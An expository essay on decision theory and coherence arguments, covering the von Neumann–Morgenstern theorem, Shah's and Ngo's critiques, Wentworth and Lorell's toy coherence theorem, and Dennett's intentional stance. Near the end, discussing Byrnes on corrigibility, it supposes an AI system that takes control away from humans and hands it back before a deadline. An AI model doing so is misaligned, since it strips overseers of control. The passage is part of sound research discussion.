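# What Makes Separate Choices Add Up to the Behaviour of One Goal-Directed Agent

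## What it means for separate choices to belong to one agent

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from what it believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, though economists also apply the theory to firms and computer scientists to machines. Much of the theory concerns one choice at a time, but agents also plan ahead, change their minds after thinking longer, and have dispositions to act in situations that never arise. Describing all of this as one agent pursuing one goal assumes that the choices fit together, and we need some vocabulary to explain how.

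### A tree with one chance event and two choices

Suppose a commuter travels to work by bicycle or by bus. The morning is dry with probability 0.75 and wet with probability 0.25, and she sees which before she leaves. Cycling is quick and pleasant on a dry morning but leaves her soaked on a wet one. The bus is slow but keeps her dry in any weather.

A decision tree is a diagram of such a situation. Tarsney (2025) describes its standard parts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The agent determines which branch is followed at a choice node, while a chance event determines this at a chance node, with a fixed probability for each branch. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. The commuter's tree starts with a chance node for the weather, and each of its two branches leads to a choice node where she picks the bicycle or the bus. The three possible outcomes are a pleasant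 ride, a slow ride and a soaking.

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent might face. A plan is a policy that she adopts at one time for the choices ahead of her in a decision tree (Tarsney calls this a "strategy"). The commuter has four plans, since she has two actions at each of two choice nodes. Once she chooses a plan, only the weather is uncertain, so each plan amounts to a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes.

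To compare lotteries, she needs to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. A utility function captures both by assigning higher numbers to outcomes she prefers more. If the pleasant ride is 10 and the soaking is 0, she can find the number for the bus ride using a method developed by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. She imagines a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent between the gamble and the bus. If that happens when the pleasant ride has a 60 per cent chance, the bus ride gets a 6. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

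| Plan | Lottery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle if dry, bus if wet | 0.75 pleasant, 0.25 slow | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 |
| Cycle in any weather | 0.75 pleasant, 0.25 soaked | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 |
| Bus in any weather | slow for certain | 6 |
| Bus if dry, cycle if wet | 0.75 slow, 0.25 soaked | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.5 |

An observer who cannot ask her about gambles has to go by what she does. If she takes the bus on a wet morning with a working bicycle in the hall, the observer can infer that she prefers a slow ride to getting soaked. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choice between available options a revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice and is distinct from it. Either way, the observer learns little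 from one morning, because her plan covers both wet and dry weather and the observer sees only what she does in the wet.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The commuter's utilities were stipulated for the sake of the example. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked in 1944 what an agent's preferences must be like for such numbers to exist at all. They started from bare preferences between lotteries and laid down four axioms:

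- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. (For the commuter it was the gamble at 60 per cent.)
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, in the same proportion, leaves her preference between them unchanged. If she prefers the bus to a soaking, she also prefers a coin toss between the bus and a day at home to a coin toss between a soaking and a day at home.

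They proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$, the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$ if and only if

$$\sum_{o} L(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o} M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $o$. An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, whether or not she has ever done such a sum. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The commuter's 0, 6 and 10 could as well be 0, 0.6 and 1, but they could not be 0, 5 and 10.

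Each axiom has critics. Someone might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. This violates completeness if preferences are judgements, but if they are only choices, completeness holds trivially because she must pick something. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is the most contested of the four, because an agent who satisfies it cannot care about how the possible outcomes of a gamble combine.

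More importantly, the theorem concerns only the preferences between lotteries that an agent has at one moment, and nobody will ever offer her most of those lotteries. It doesn't address later choices, learning, or whether she later acts on the preferences she has now. The commuter could satisfy all four axioms on Monday evening, and again on Tuesday morning with a different utility function. The theorem would apply to her both times, even if on Tuesday she did what she would have paid on Monday to prevent.

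Getting from the ranking to behaviour in a tree therefore requires a further assumption. Tarsney assumes that the agent has a single utility function and, in any tree, follows a strategy whose lottery has at least as much expected utility as any other available. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". Another approach is to allow an outcome to be a whole trajectory, a complete history of what happened and what the agent did, as Levine (2026) does in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The theorem then covers behaviour over time in one sense, since the agent ranks lotteries over entire histories. But it still concerns her ranking at one time, and she may rank histories differently later.

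### Agent-moments and the relations between them

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes between an agent-moment and an agent over time. An agent-moment is an agent at the moment it makes a single decision. An agent over time is a collection of agent-moments "which we group together into a single identity". The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent-moment. Whether we can learn anything from them about an agent over time depends on how its agent-moments are related.

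The definition leaves the observer to decide which choices to group together. For people, a continuous body and memory are usually enough to decide this. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that they may not be enough for software. An operator can move an agent's memory to new hardware or make two copies of it, which leaves it unclear which copy, if either, has to honour the original's commitments. Even when memory is enough to identify the agent, it does not make the agent's choices fit together. The commuter can still undo on Tuesday what she decided on Monday, even though she remembers all of it.

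Agreement alone does not make a single agent either. Demski and colleagues also consider agent-moments that belong to different agents, such as a human and an AI system, and ask when one would be content to leave the other's decisions as they are. Two such moments could agree about everything and still belong to different agents. So it seems better to take the grouping as given and ask what sort of agreement between the grouped moments would make their choices the pursuit of one goal.

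In the formal part of the paper, a policy is a map from observations to actions, and memory counts as part of the observation. We can therefore tell agent-moments apart by their observations, without needing their dates. This matters because two agent-moments can be related in ways other than one coming before the other.

The familiar relation is still the one between choices made at different times. In the evening, a man sets his alarm for six so that he can go running, but at six he turns it off and sleeps until eight. He has failed to follow his plan, because he reached the situation he planned for, learned nothing new, and did something else. If he had looked out, seen ice on the road and gone back to bed, he would have been keeping to his plan, since a sensible plan to go running allows for ice.

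Agent-moments can also differ in how much reasoning lies behind them. The usual term for this is logical time, an informal ordering of computations by which depends on which. Demski, in *Logical Time*, gives the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays the game out in imagination, loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game comes logically before the real move because the real move depends on how it went. In an everyday case of inconsistency, a diner glances at the bill and agrees to split it evenly, then adds up her own dishes and refuses. Every price was in front of her when she agreed, so she has learned nothing new about the world and has only done arithmetic. An agent with unlimited computing power would never be in her position, and Levine counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture. Later choices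 usually have more reasoning behind them, but a tired snap answer at midnight may have less than the one given at noon.

The last relation holds between agent-moments in different branches. The commuter on a wet Tuesday and the commuter on a dry Tuesday are alternatives, not earlier and later versions of each other. Only one of them will exist, but they can still disagree. Suppose a girl and her brother toss a coin to decide who washes up. She holds him to the result if she wins but demands the best of three if she loses. Within its own branch, each response serves her wish to avoid the washing-up. Together they are a bad way to pursue that wish, because a brother who sees through the policy will stop tossing coins with her. Someone watching a single evening wouldn't notice anything wrong with her choice, because they wouldn't see what she would have done if the coin had landed the other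 way.

The ways of repairing a disagreement also differ. An earlier self can bind a later one, as the runner might by putting the alarm clock across the room, and a later self can remember what the earlier one intended. A more careful calculation can correct a hasty one. Selves in different branches cannot communicate or influence each other, so any agreement between them must come from following the same rule or from something that happened before the branches divided.

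### Fitting a goal, having one, and being required to have one

People tend to conflate three questions when they ask whether behaviour is goal-directed. The first is whether an observer can find a goal that fits the behaviour. The second is whether a goal organises the behaviour, so that the agent makes these choices because of what they lead to. The third is whether rationality requires an agent's behaviour to be organised in this way.

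It is easy to find a goal that fits an agent's behaviour. The worst of the commuter's four plans, taking the bus on dry mornings and the bicycle on wet ones, is the best possible plan for someone who enjoys cycling only in the rain. It is equally good for someone who hates getting wet and believes that the weather always turns just after she sets off. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world from behaviour alone, because many pairings fit the same behaviour. An observer who may describe the outcomes however he likes can fit a goal to any behaviour. Behaviour that maximises some utility function, with no limit on what the function may range over, is therefore consistent only in a weak sense. It is coherent in the sense that matters for agency when the separate choices jointly serve a kind of goal that the observer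 specified before seeing them.

Whether a goal organises behaviour depends on what produces that behaviour. A second commuter might have no thought of staying dry and just do whatever her neighbour does. If the neighbour is sensible, the two women may make identical choices for a year. Then the council puts a roof over the cycle path. The woman who wants to stay dry starts cycling in the rain, and the other waits to see what her neighbour does. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". The word "whatever" is important because it allows the means to change while the favoured outcome stays the same. Somebody who treats preferences purely as a record of past choices cannot tell the two commuters apart while their choices match, because that takes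 at least some account of what each of them would do if things were different.

The usual argument about what rationality requires appeals to penalties for inconsistency. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the name for theorems on which an agent suffers a penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour can be viewed as consistent in some way. In its example, an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with pineapple, it pays a penny to switch to onion, then switches for free to mushroom and back to pineapple. This course of action is dominated, because the agent ends up with its original slice and a penny less when it could have kept both.

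Arbital lists the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem among the coherence theorems. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* objects that this theorem does not concern dominated strategies or exploitation, and that arguments which do establish a penalty rely on substantive further assumptions. The objection is clearly right about the theorem itself, which connects axioms with a way of representing preferences and involves no penalty. The pizza argument does involve a penalty, but only after three trades, and only for an agent that accepts each trade without looking ahead to the next. The argument therefore already assumes something about how agent-moments are related over time.

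Even a successful argument of this kind might not show that an agent has goals. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the four axioms, and its utility function assigns every outcome the same number. It is not pursuing anything, even though nobody can make it worse off by its own preferences.

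## When fitting a goal to behaviour says something

An agent that is indifferent to everything satisfies the axioms without having a goal. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this is far from the only such case. He was responding to an argument about advanced AI that readers often take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to that argument, an agent that violates the axioms will sometimes follow a dominated course of action, and a highly capable agent won't make mistakes of that kind that humans could have predicted, so it will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah accepts this much, but rejects the further conclusion that we should therefore expect the agent to pursue some goal with great skill.

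### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah starts from the premise that every policy maximises some utility function. Suppose we know a system's whole policy, so that for any history $h$ of what it has observed and done so far, we know which action $a$ it would take next. We can then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

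A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score. His other premise is that some policies pursue no goal in the ordinary sense. He imagines a robot that only twitches because a random number generator drives its motors, and an agent that takes the same action whatever happens. Both maximise a utility function of the kind just defined but have no goal, so maximising some utility function isn't enough for having one.

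Twitching isn't the robot's goal. If it breaks down on Thursday, the function we fit to it assigns 1 to lying still from then on. Unlike this robot, one that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, extends the construction to every object in the universe by assigning 1 to the consequences its behaviour actually has and 0 to any others it might have had. He agrees with Shah that fitting such a function to an object doesn't make its behaviour goal-directed.

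The formula needs a small repair, because a system can depart from the policy once and still collect points afterwards. If the policy is to switch off after ten steps, a system could disobey at the tenth step, lose one point, and then go back to obeying the policy and collect points for years. We can prevent this by awarding points only while the entire history agrees with the policy, so that a single departure forfeits all later points. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal for training AI systems on a learned model of what their users want, contains a similar function. It rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$, the set of histories in which the system behaves well. Any policy that is optimal for this reward then behaves well. The paper presents this result as encouraging, because it means that good behaviour is optimal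 for some reward function, whatever good behaviour turns out to be (though a model may be unable to learn that function). Shah's point is that every other behaviour is also optimal for some reward function, so we can't predict what a system will do from the fact that such a function exists.

Most of the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concern lotteries. In a world without chance, they require only a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. If an outcome is a complete history, an observer sees only one outcome and can always rank it first, so some ranking fits whatever the agent does.

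The function doesn't even have to depend on the whole history. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from numerical rewards, and engineers usually use a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any policy that assigns a single action to each state is optimal for some Markovian reward, and calls this version of the problem "rather trivial". The paper then sets a harder test, in which the reward has to rank all policies in the same order as the task does. It gives the reason that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

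Many tasks fail this harder test. If a task involves several rewards, a single Markovian reward can reproduce its ranking only when the task amounts to maximising a fixed weighted sum of them. Suppose an agent can collect either of two rewards at each step and wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. Its best next choice may depend on what it has already collected, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect that. So finding a reward function that fits can be informative, provided that the test is demanding enough or we restrict what the function may depend on.

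Shah thinks humans may well build goal-directed systems. He claims that this would follow from what people build and how they train it, and that the mathematics alone doesn't establish it. Grace replies that coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling anything out.

### World-states and world-trajectories

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, mostly sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The claim about capable agents concerns what we would see them do over months or years, which the axioms don't address. Ngo therefore needs a definition of coherence that applies to observed behaviour. He considers two, which differ in what the utility function assigns values to.

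In the state definition, an outcome is a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Behaviour is coherent if we can give each state $s$ a fixed value $r(s)$ such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, where the value $V(s)$ of being in a state satisfies

$$V(s)=r(s)+\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. This is a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is what that state is worth in itself plus the value of the best course of action from there. An agent of this kind considers the past only as evidence about the present and future.

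In the trajectory definition, an outcome is a world-trajectory, everything that happens from the beginning of the universe to the end. The agent's choices may then depend on the past in any way. Shah's construction applies directly, and no set of observed choices is incoherent.

Ngo compares the definitions using a traveller who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley, and 50 more to return to San Francisco. According to the trajectory definition, she may simply prefer histories that contain a round trip. The state definition gives the verdict that Yudkowsky wanted from examples like this. Let $V_F$, $V_J$ and $V_B$ be the values to her, in dollars, of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. She could have stayed in each city for free, so her choices require

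$$V_J-50\geq V_F,\qquad V_B-50\geq V_J,\qquad V_F-50\geq V_B.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $-150\geq 0$, so no values fit.

However, this calculation treats the San Francisco she returns to as the state she left. By the time she gets back, she is a few hours older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If we call this new state $F'$, her choices show that she prefers $J$ to $F$, $B$ to $J$ and $F'$ to $B$, which isn't a circle. Nobody returns to exactly the same state, so no series of choices can be incoherent on the state definition either. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, which we would call inconsistent. Strictly speaking, though, the second offer was of an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one, and the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that difference.

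We could try to avoid this by describing states more coarsely, leaving out sunburn and memories, but a coarse description can also leave out things that matter. In a 2025 discussion, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…*, one participant mentions people who take the train to work in the morning and home again in the evening. They too pay to end up where they started, and they don't regret buying either ticket. An observer has to include the time of day in the state to make sense of this, but the definition of a state doesn't specify which details to include.

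Even a very detailed snapshot of the world omits some things that people want. Ngo imagines an author who wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person will read it every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't settle whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have disappeared or been forged. Ngo credits Shah with a similar example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. One could object that the laws of physics are reversible, so the exact state of every particle does record the past. Ngo answers that expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on physics at that level, and that if states did record everything, preferences over states would have all the same problems as preferences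 over trajectories.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a formal counterpart to the book example. A task in their paper is a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours or a partial ranking of trajectories, and they find tasks of each kind that no Markovian reward can express. Fitting a reward can therefore fail in their setting, and they give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But the algorithms only work if someone has specified the states in advance, and nobody has done so for Ngo's traveller.

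Ngo concludes that we should give up formal coherence for predicting real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and doesn't exclude goals that humans actually have. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the essay's broad argument. His doubt seems justified, at least about the state definition. It excludes almost nothing if states are detailed enough, and it excludes the commuter on the train if they are coarse. It also has a loophole, because any behaviour is consistent with valuing all states equally.

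### Local relations in a cache

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, responds to Shah differently. He accepts that some function over whole trajectories fits any system, but he thinks coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over particular things, usually things far in the future. He begins his explanation with a simple computer program.

The program computes the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. It caches every number it computes to avoid repeating work. Suppose a fault changes one entry, so that three neighbouring entries are now 3, 5 and 11. We can tell that something is wrong from these three alone, because 3 plus 5 isn't 11. And if the first two entries are right and every later entry is the sum of the two before it, the whole cache is right, however long it is.

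Wentworth uses "coherence" to mean that the small parts of a thing have relations we can check one at a time, and that these relations together guarantee something about the whole. A mathematical proof works the same way. We check each step separately, and if every step is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises.

The rule for adding neighbours determines the sequence only once the first two entries are fixed. A cache that starts with 2 and 1 and continues with 3, 4, 7 and 11 also satisfies the rule.

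A program that plans ahead can also use a cache. In Wentworth's example, a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it using a few permitted operations. Only the final number earns points. For every number and every turn, the cache stores the best final score that the player can still reach. If she has 23, for instance, she can keep it or move to 22, 25 or 70, so the entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the largest of the four entries for those numbers at turn 6. In general, if $T$ is the final time and $u(s)$ is the value of ending in state $s$, the cache must satisfy

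$$V(s,t)=\max_{s'}V(s',t+1)\quad\text{for } t<T,\qquad V(s,T)=u(s),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that the player can reach from $s$ in one step. This is the Bellman condition without chance and without any reward along the way.

If the condition holds throughout the cache, the player can achieve the best possible result by looking only one turn ahead. Each turn, she moves to the available state with the highest entry. Because of the condition, that entry equals the entry for the state she is leaving, so the number stays the same from turn to turn and equals her score at the end.

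The goal appears only in the second equation, which corresponds to the first two Fibonacci numbers. The first equation depends only on which moves are possible, so we can look for incoherence without knowing the player's goal. Wentworth thinks people carry something like a value cache too, since we learn to value things because of what they lead to. Someone who keeps hearing that it is important to spread a certain message may come to value spreading it even if doing so serves nothing she ultimately wants, and that value would resemble the 11 in the Fibonacci cache.

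He also proposes applying the test to programs trained to estimate how valuable each action is. He says that if the estimates violate the Bellman condition, the program doesn't maximise any utility function over final states. This doesn't always follow. If we double every entry for turn 5 in the number game, where all the entries are positive, the condition now fails, but the player makes the same moves because the entries are still in the same order. It would be better to test the choices themselves.

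### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and David Lorell provide such a test in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In it, a system moves between states until a final time $T$, and its current state and action determine the next state. The policy that chooses its actions may depend on the time as well as the state. Only the final state has any value. A policy is optimal for some set of final values if it leads to the best attainable final state from every state at every time, including states that the system would never enter by following the policy.

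At any point, the policy leads to some final state $X$. If the system had made a different move and then followed the policy, it would have reached some final state $Y$. When $Y$ differs from $X$, the policy reveals a preference for $X$ over $Y$. The theorem is that a policy is optimal only for uniform final values (the same value for every final state) exactly when a chain of these revealed preferences leads from each attainable final state to every other. Some policies meet this condition, and they can't be pursuing any final state in preference to another.

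To prove it, suppose a policy is optimal for the final values $u$, and let $F(s,t)$ be the final state that it leads to from state $s$ at time $t$. If the system could have moved to $s'$, it could have ended in $F(s',t+1)$. Since the policy is optimal,

$$u(F(s,t))\geq u(F(s',t+1)).$$

So whenever the policy reveals a preference for $X$ over $Y$, we have $u(X)\geq u(Y)$. The same inequality holds if a chain of preferences leads from $X$ to $Y$. If another chain leads back from $Y$ to $X$, then $u(Y)\geq u(X)$ as well, so the two values are equal. If chains lead from every final state to every other, all the values are equal.

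If chains don't connect every pair of final states in both directions, we put two final states in the same group when chains connect them both ways. This gives at least two groups. Preferences between groups can't run in a circle, because the groups in a circle would have been a single group. We can therefore rank the groups so that every preference between groups favours the higher one, and give each final state a value equal to its group's rank. These values aren't uniform. They satisfy all the inequalities, so no single departure from the policy improves the result. Several departures can't improve it either, because undoing the last one never makes the result worse, and we can repeat this until none are left. The policy is therefore optimal for these values.

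For example, suppose a system has three states, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and two moves. Each move can take the system to any state, including its current one.

| Policy | First move | Second move | Condition on the final values | Non-uniform values that fit ($A$, $B$, $C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | Stay | Stay | All equal | None |
| Go to $C$ late | Stay | Go to $C$ | $C$ at least as good as $A$ and $B$ | 0, 0, 1 |
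| Go to $C$ early | Go to $C$ | Stay | All equal | None |
| Avoid $C$ | Stay | Stay in $A$ or $B$; go from $C$ to $A$ | $A$ and $B$ equal, and at least as good as $C$ | 1, 1, 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell show that such policies exist with the example of a policy that always stays put. At $A$, it stays although it could go to $B$ or $C$, so $A$ must be at least as good as both. The same reasoning applies to $B$ and $C$, so all three have the same value. A rock has this policy. Shah's construction gives the rock a utility function over histories, but if value depends only on where the rock ends up, the only function that fits makes every place equally good.

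The two policies that go to $C$ are harder to tell apart, because both reach it from any starting state. But the early one stays wherever it is on its second move. If something put the system in $A$ with one move left, it would stay there even though it could reach $C$. This reveals a preference for $A$ over $C$ that conflicts with the rest of its behaviour. An observer who watched only complete, undisturbed runs would never discover the difference. To apply the theorem, they have to know what the policy does in states the system doesn't normally enter.

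The result disappears if we allow value to depend on the intermediate steps. The policy of staying put becomes optimal if each stay earns a point. In fact we can choose any policy $\pi$, together with any numbers $V(s,t)$ as the values of being in each state at each time, and find rewards that justify both. Let the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ at time $t$ be

$$r(s,s',t)=V(s,t)-V(s',t+1)-c(s,s',t),$$

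where $c$ is 0 if $\pi$ makes that move and 1 if it doesn't. The reward for a move plus the value of the state it leads to is then $V(s,t)$ for the move $\pi$ makes, and one less for every other move. So the policy is optimal and the Bellman condition, with rewards included, holds everywhere. An observer who can choose the rewards at every step is back with Shah's twitching robot.

Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. If we can put charges wherever we like, we can produce an enormous variety of fields, but in a region without charges the field must satisfy strict equations. A goal constrains behaviour in a similar way during stretches when nothing the agent cares about is happening yet. The theorem could still be informative if the agent valued more than the final state, for example if it received rewards at a few scattered times with long enough gaps between them.

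An approximate version covers systems that optimise imperfectly. If a policy always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable final value, each revealed preference for $X$ over $Y$ implies only that $u(X)\geq u(Y)-\varepsilon$, and a chain of $k$ preferences from $X$ to $Y$ implies only that $u(X)\geq u(Y)-k\varepsilon$. In the example, staying put can be this close to optimal only if all three final values lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The approximation gets worse when many final states are connected only through long chains, because the small differences can add up. A policy may then be nearly optimal even though the values at the two ends of a chain are far apart.

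This argument doesn't involve a trader, because the system only has to choose between moves available in the world. It therefore avoids the objection, common among critics of coherence arguments, that nobody will really run a money pump on them, meaning a series of losing trades like the one with the pizza slices.

### Uncertainty, memory and the value of final states

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. They expect that random transitions between states would be easy to add. Allowing for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in is much harder, and they say that this "completely destroys the proof". If the agent can't tell $A$ from $B$, it can't pick a different move for each. Its best move depends on how likely it thinks each state is, and it may do better to find out which one it is in first. An observer then has to work out the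 agent's beliefs as well as its values. Strange enough beliefs can justify almost any choice, as with the commuter who believes that the weather turns whenever she leaves the house.

The system also has no memory apart from its state. Suppose a building's front and side doors open onto the same hall, which leads to rooms $A$ and $B$. A visitor goes to $A$ if she came in at the front and to $B$ if she came in at the side. If the final states are just the two rooms, her preferences are inconsistent and the rooms must have equal value. If the final state also includes which door she used, there are four final states and no conflict. When the state contains the whole history, two different paths never lead to the same state, and every policy is optimal for some non-uniform final values if there is more than one final state. The traveller's return to $F'$ is another example of this.

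A defender of the theorem can reply that different paths do lead to the same result, as far as anyone can measure. Suppose a man says he only wants a certain ledger to show, in 2050, that he never told a lie. He could lie for years and then alter the ledger just before the deadline. If he refuses to do this, he seems to care about lying and not only about the ledger. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, caring about its contents would amount to caring about the whole trajectory, and calling that a preference about 2050 would only be a choice of words. I think this is a good reply in any particular case where people agree about what counts as the same result, but it doesn't give a general rule for deciding that.

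Critics also ask why utility should range over final states. The theorem assumes that it does, and no other theorem shows that capable agents must have preferences of this kind. The 2025 discussion mentioned above opened with the question of which utility functions count as reasonable, using chess engines as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, maximises utility just as well as the modern engine Stockfish if each engine's utility function is a table of the moves it prefers in each position. Wentworth replied by pointing to the toy theorem, and he agreed that by "reasonable" he means concerned with some future state of the world. If only the result of the game has value, Deep Blue falls short whenever it misses an available win, but we knew to look at the result because we know what chess players want.

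Shah and Wentworth therefore disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth shows that a policy must meet certain conditions to steer towards distant states, and a rock doesn't meet them. Shah wants a reason to think that a given system steers towards distant states at all, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that an agent can care both about a distant result and about how it acts in the meantime. A restaurant customer who makes the circular pizza trades is wasting his money if he cares about which pizza he eats, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. Byrnes thinks that people mix the two kinds of preference all the time, and that engineers could build AI systems that do so too. For example, a system might want there to be many paperclips eventually and also want humans to remain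 in control throughout. The second preference covers the whole period rather than just the final state, since a system could take control away from humans and hand it back just before the end. Byrnes still expects powerful AI systems to have some preferences about the distant future.

The three-state example shows what happens when we fit only final values to an agent of this mixed kind. In state $A$ a man has debts and no job, in $B$ he has debts and a job, and in $C$ he is free of debt. He can get from $A$ to $C$ in one move only by fraud, but he can do it honestly in two moves through $B$. If he is in $A$ with two moves left, he takes the job and then pays off his debts. If he is in $A$ with one move left, he stays there because he won't commit fraud. Staying implies that $A$ is at least as good as $C$, while paying his debts from $B$ implies that $C$ is at least as good as $A$. Values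 of 1, 0 and 1 for $A$, $B$ and $C$ fit everything he does, but they imply that he finds having debts and no job exactly as good as being free of debt.

A better description assigns a value of 1 to being free of debt, 0 to the other two states, and a penalty of 2 to fraud. It fits all his choices and explains why he takes the job. But it attaches value to a move, and an observer who can value every move separately can fit any behaviour. Still, one penalty for a recognisable kind of act is much simpler than a list of rewards for whatever he happens to do, and we could test it by giving him the chance to commit a different fraud.

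## Tests that separate a goal-directed system from one that merely fits a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have based tests for goals on the two advantages of the debtor's single penalty, which are that it is simple and that it yields predictions about new situations. Two heating controllers are enough to compare the tests.

### Two controllers with the same record

A thermostat and a timer each control the heater in a separate room, and both contain a clock and a thermometer. The thermostat uses only the thermometer and runs the heater when the room is cold. The timer uses only the clock and runs the heater every night and never during the day.

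The first week has seven mild days and seven freezing nights. An observer records whether each heater ran during each of the fourteen half-days. The two records are identical, and both rooms are always comfortable. A utility function that assigns 1 to a comfortable half-day and 0 to any other fits both records. In the second week, three of the nights are mild. The thermostat leaves its heater off on those nights, but the timer runs its heater anyway and the room gets far too hot.

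No test can tell the controllers apart using only the first week's record, just as no test could tell the two commuters apart using only the year in which they made the same choices.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from the system's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the system will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

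Dennett argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On his view, whether this strategy works is an objective fact, but the pattern it picks out is visible only to someone who adopts the strategy. He applies it to people, clams, chess computers and a thermostat, which he describes as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

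The timer is like the alarm clock. The design stance predicts its behaviour perfectly, and the intentional stance gets every mild night wrong. The thermostat is harder to classify, because both stances predict its behaviour in both weeks. We can say that it wants a comfortable room or that cold closes a switch. If a goal is real only to the extent that attributing it gives better predictions than other descriptions of similar complexity, the thermostat's goal is barely real.

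*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* uses a "unity condition" to explain what a system that merely fits a goal lacks. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. The goal unites this behaviour, but no single chemical explanation covers all of it and nothing else. In a thermostat, one switch accounts for everything the goal would explain. A person who wanted a warm room would also shut the window, and would light a fire if the heater broke. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett describes patterns of this kind as absorbing physical perturbations. A thermostat absorbs little besides changes in the weather.

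### Counting the length of a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares descriptions by their length as messages. He prints a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars, and has a computer add random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits if there are few errors, but is no shorter if there are very many. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

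The simplicity test applies this to behaviour. It says that a system has a goal if stating the goal is much shorter than listing what the system does. Ronny Fernandez used this test to answer Shah. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world and choose whatever best promotes the consequences of the twitching. The second program would be longer and wouldn't predict any better, so the robot has no goal. A chess program passes the test because a person can predict its next move far more easily by looking for winning moves than by working through its code on paper.

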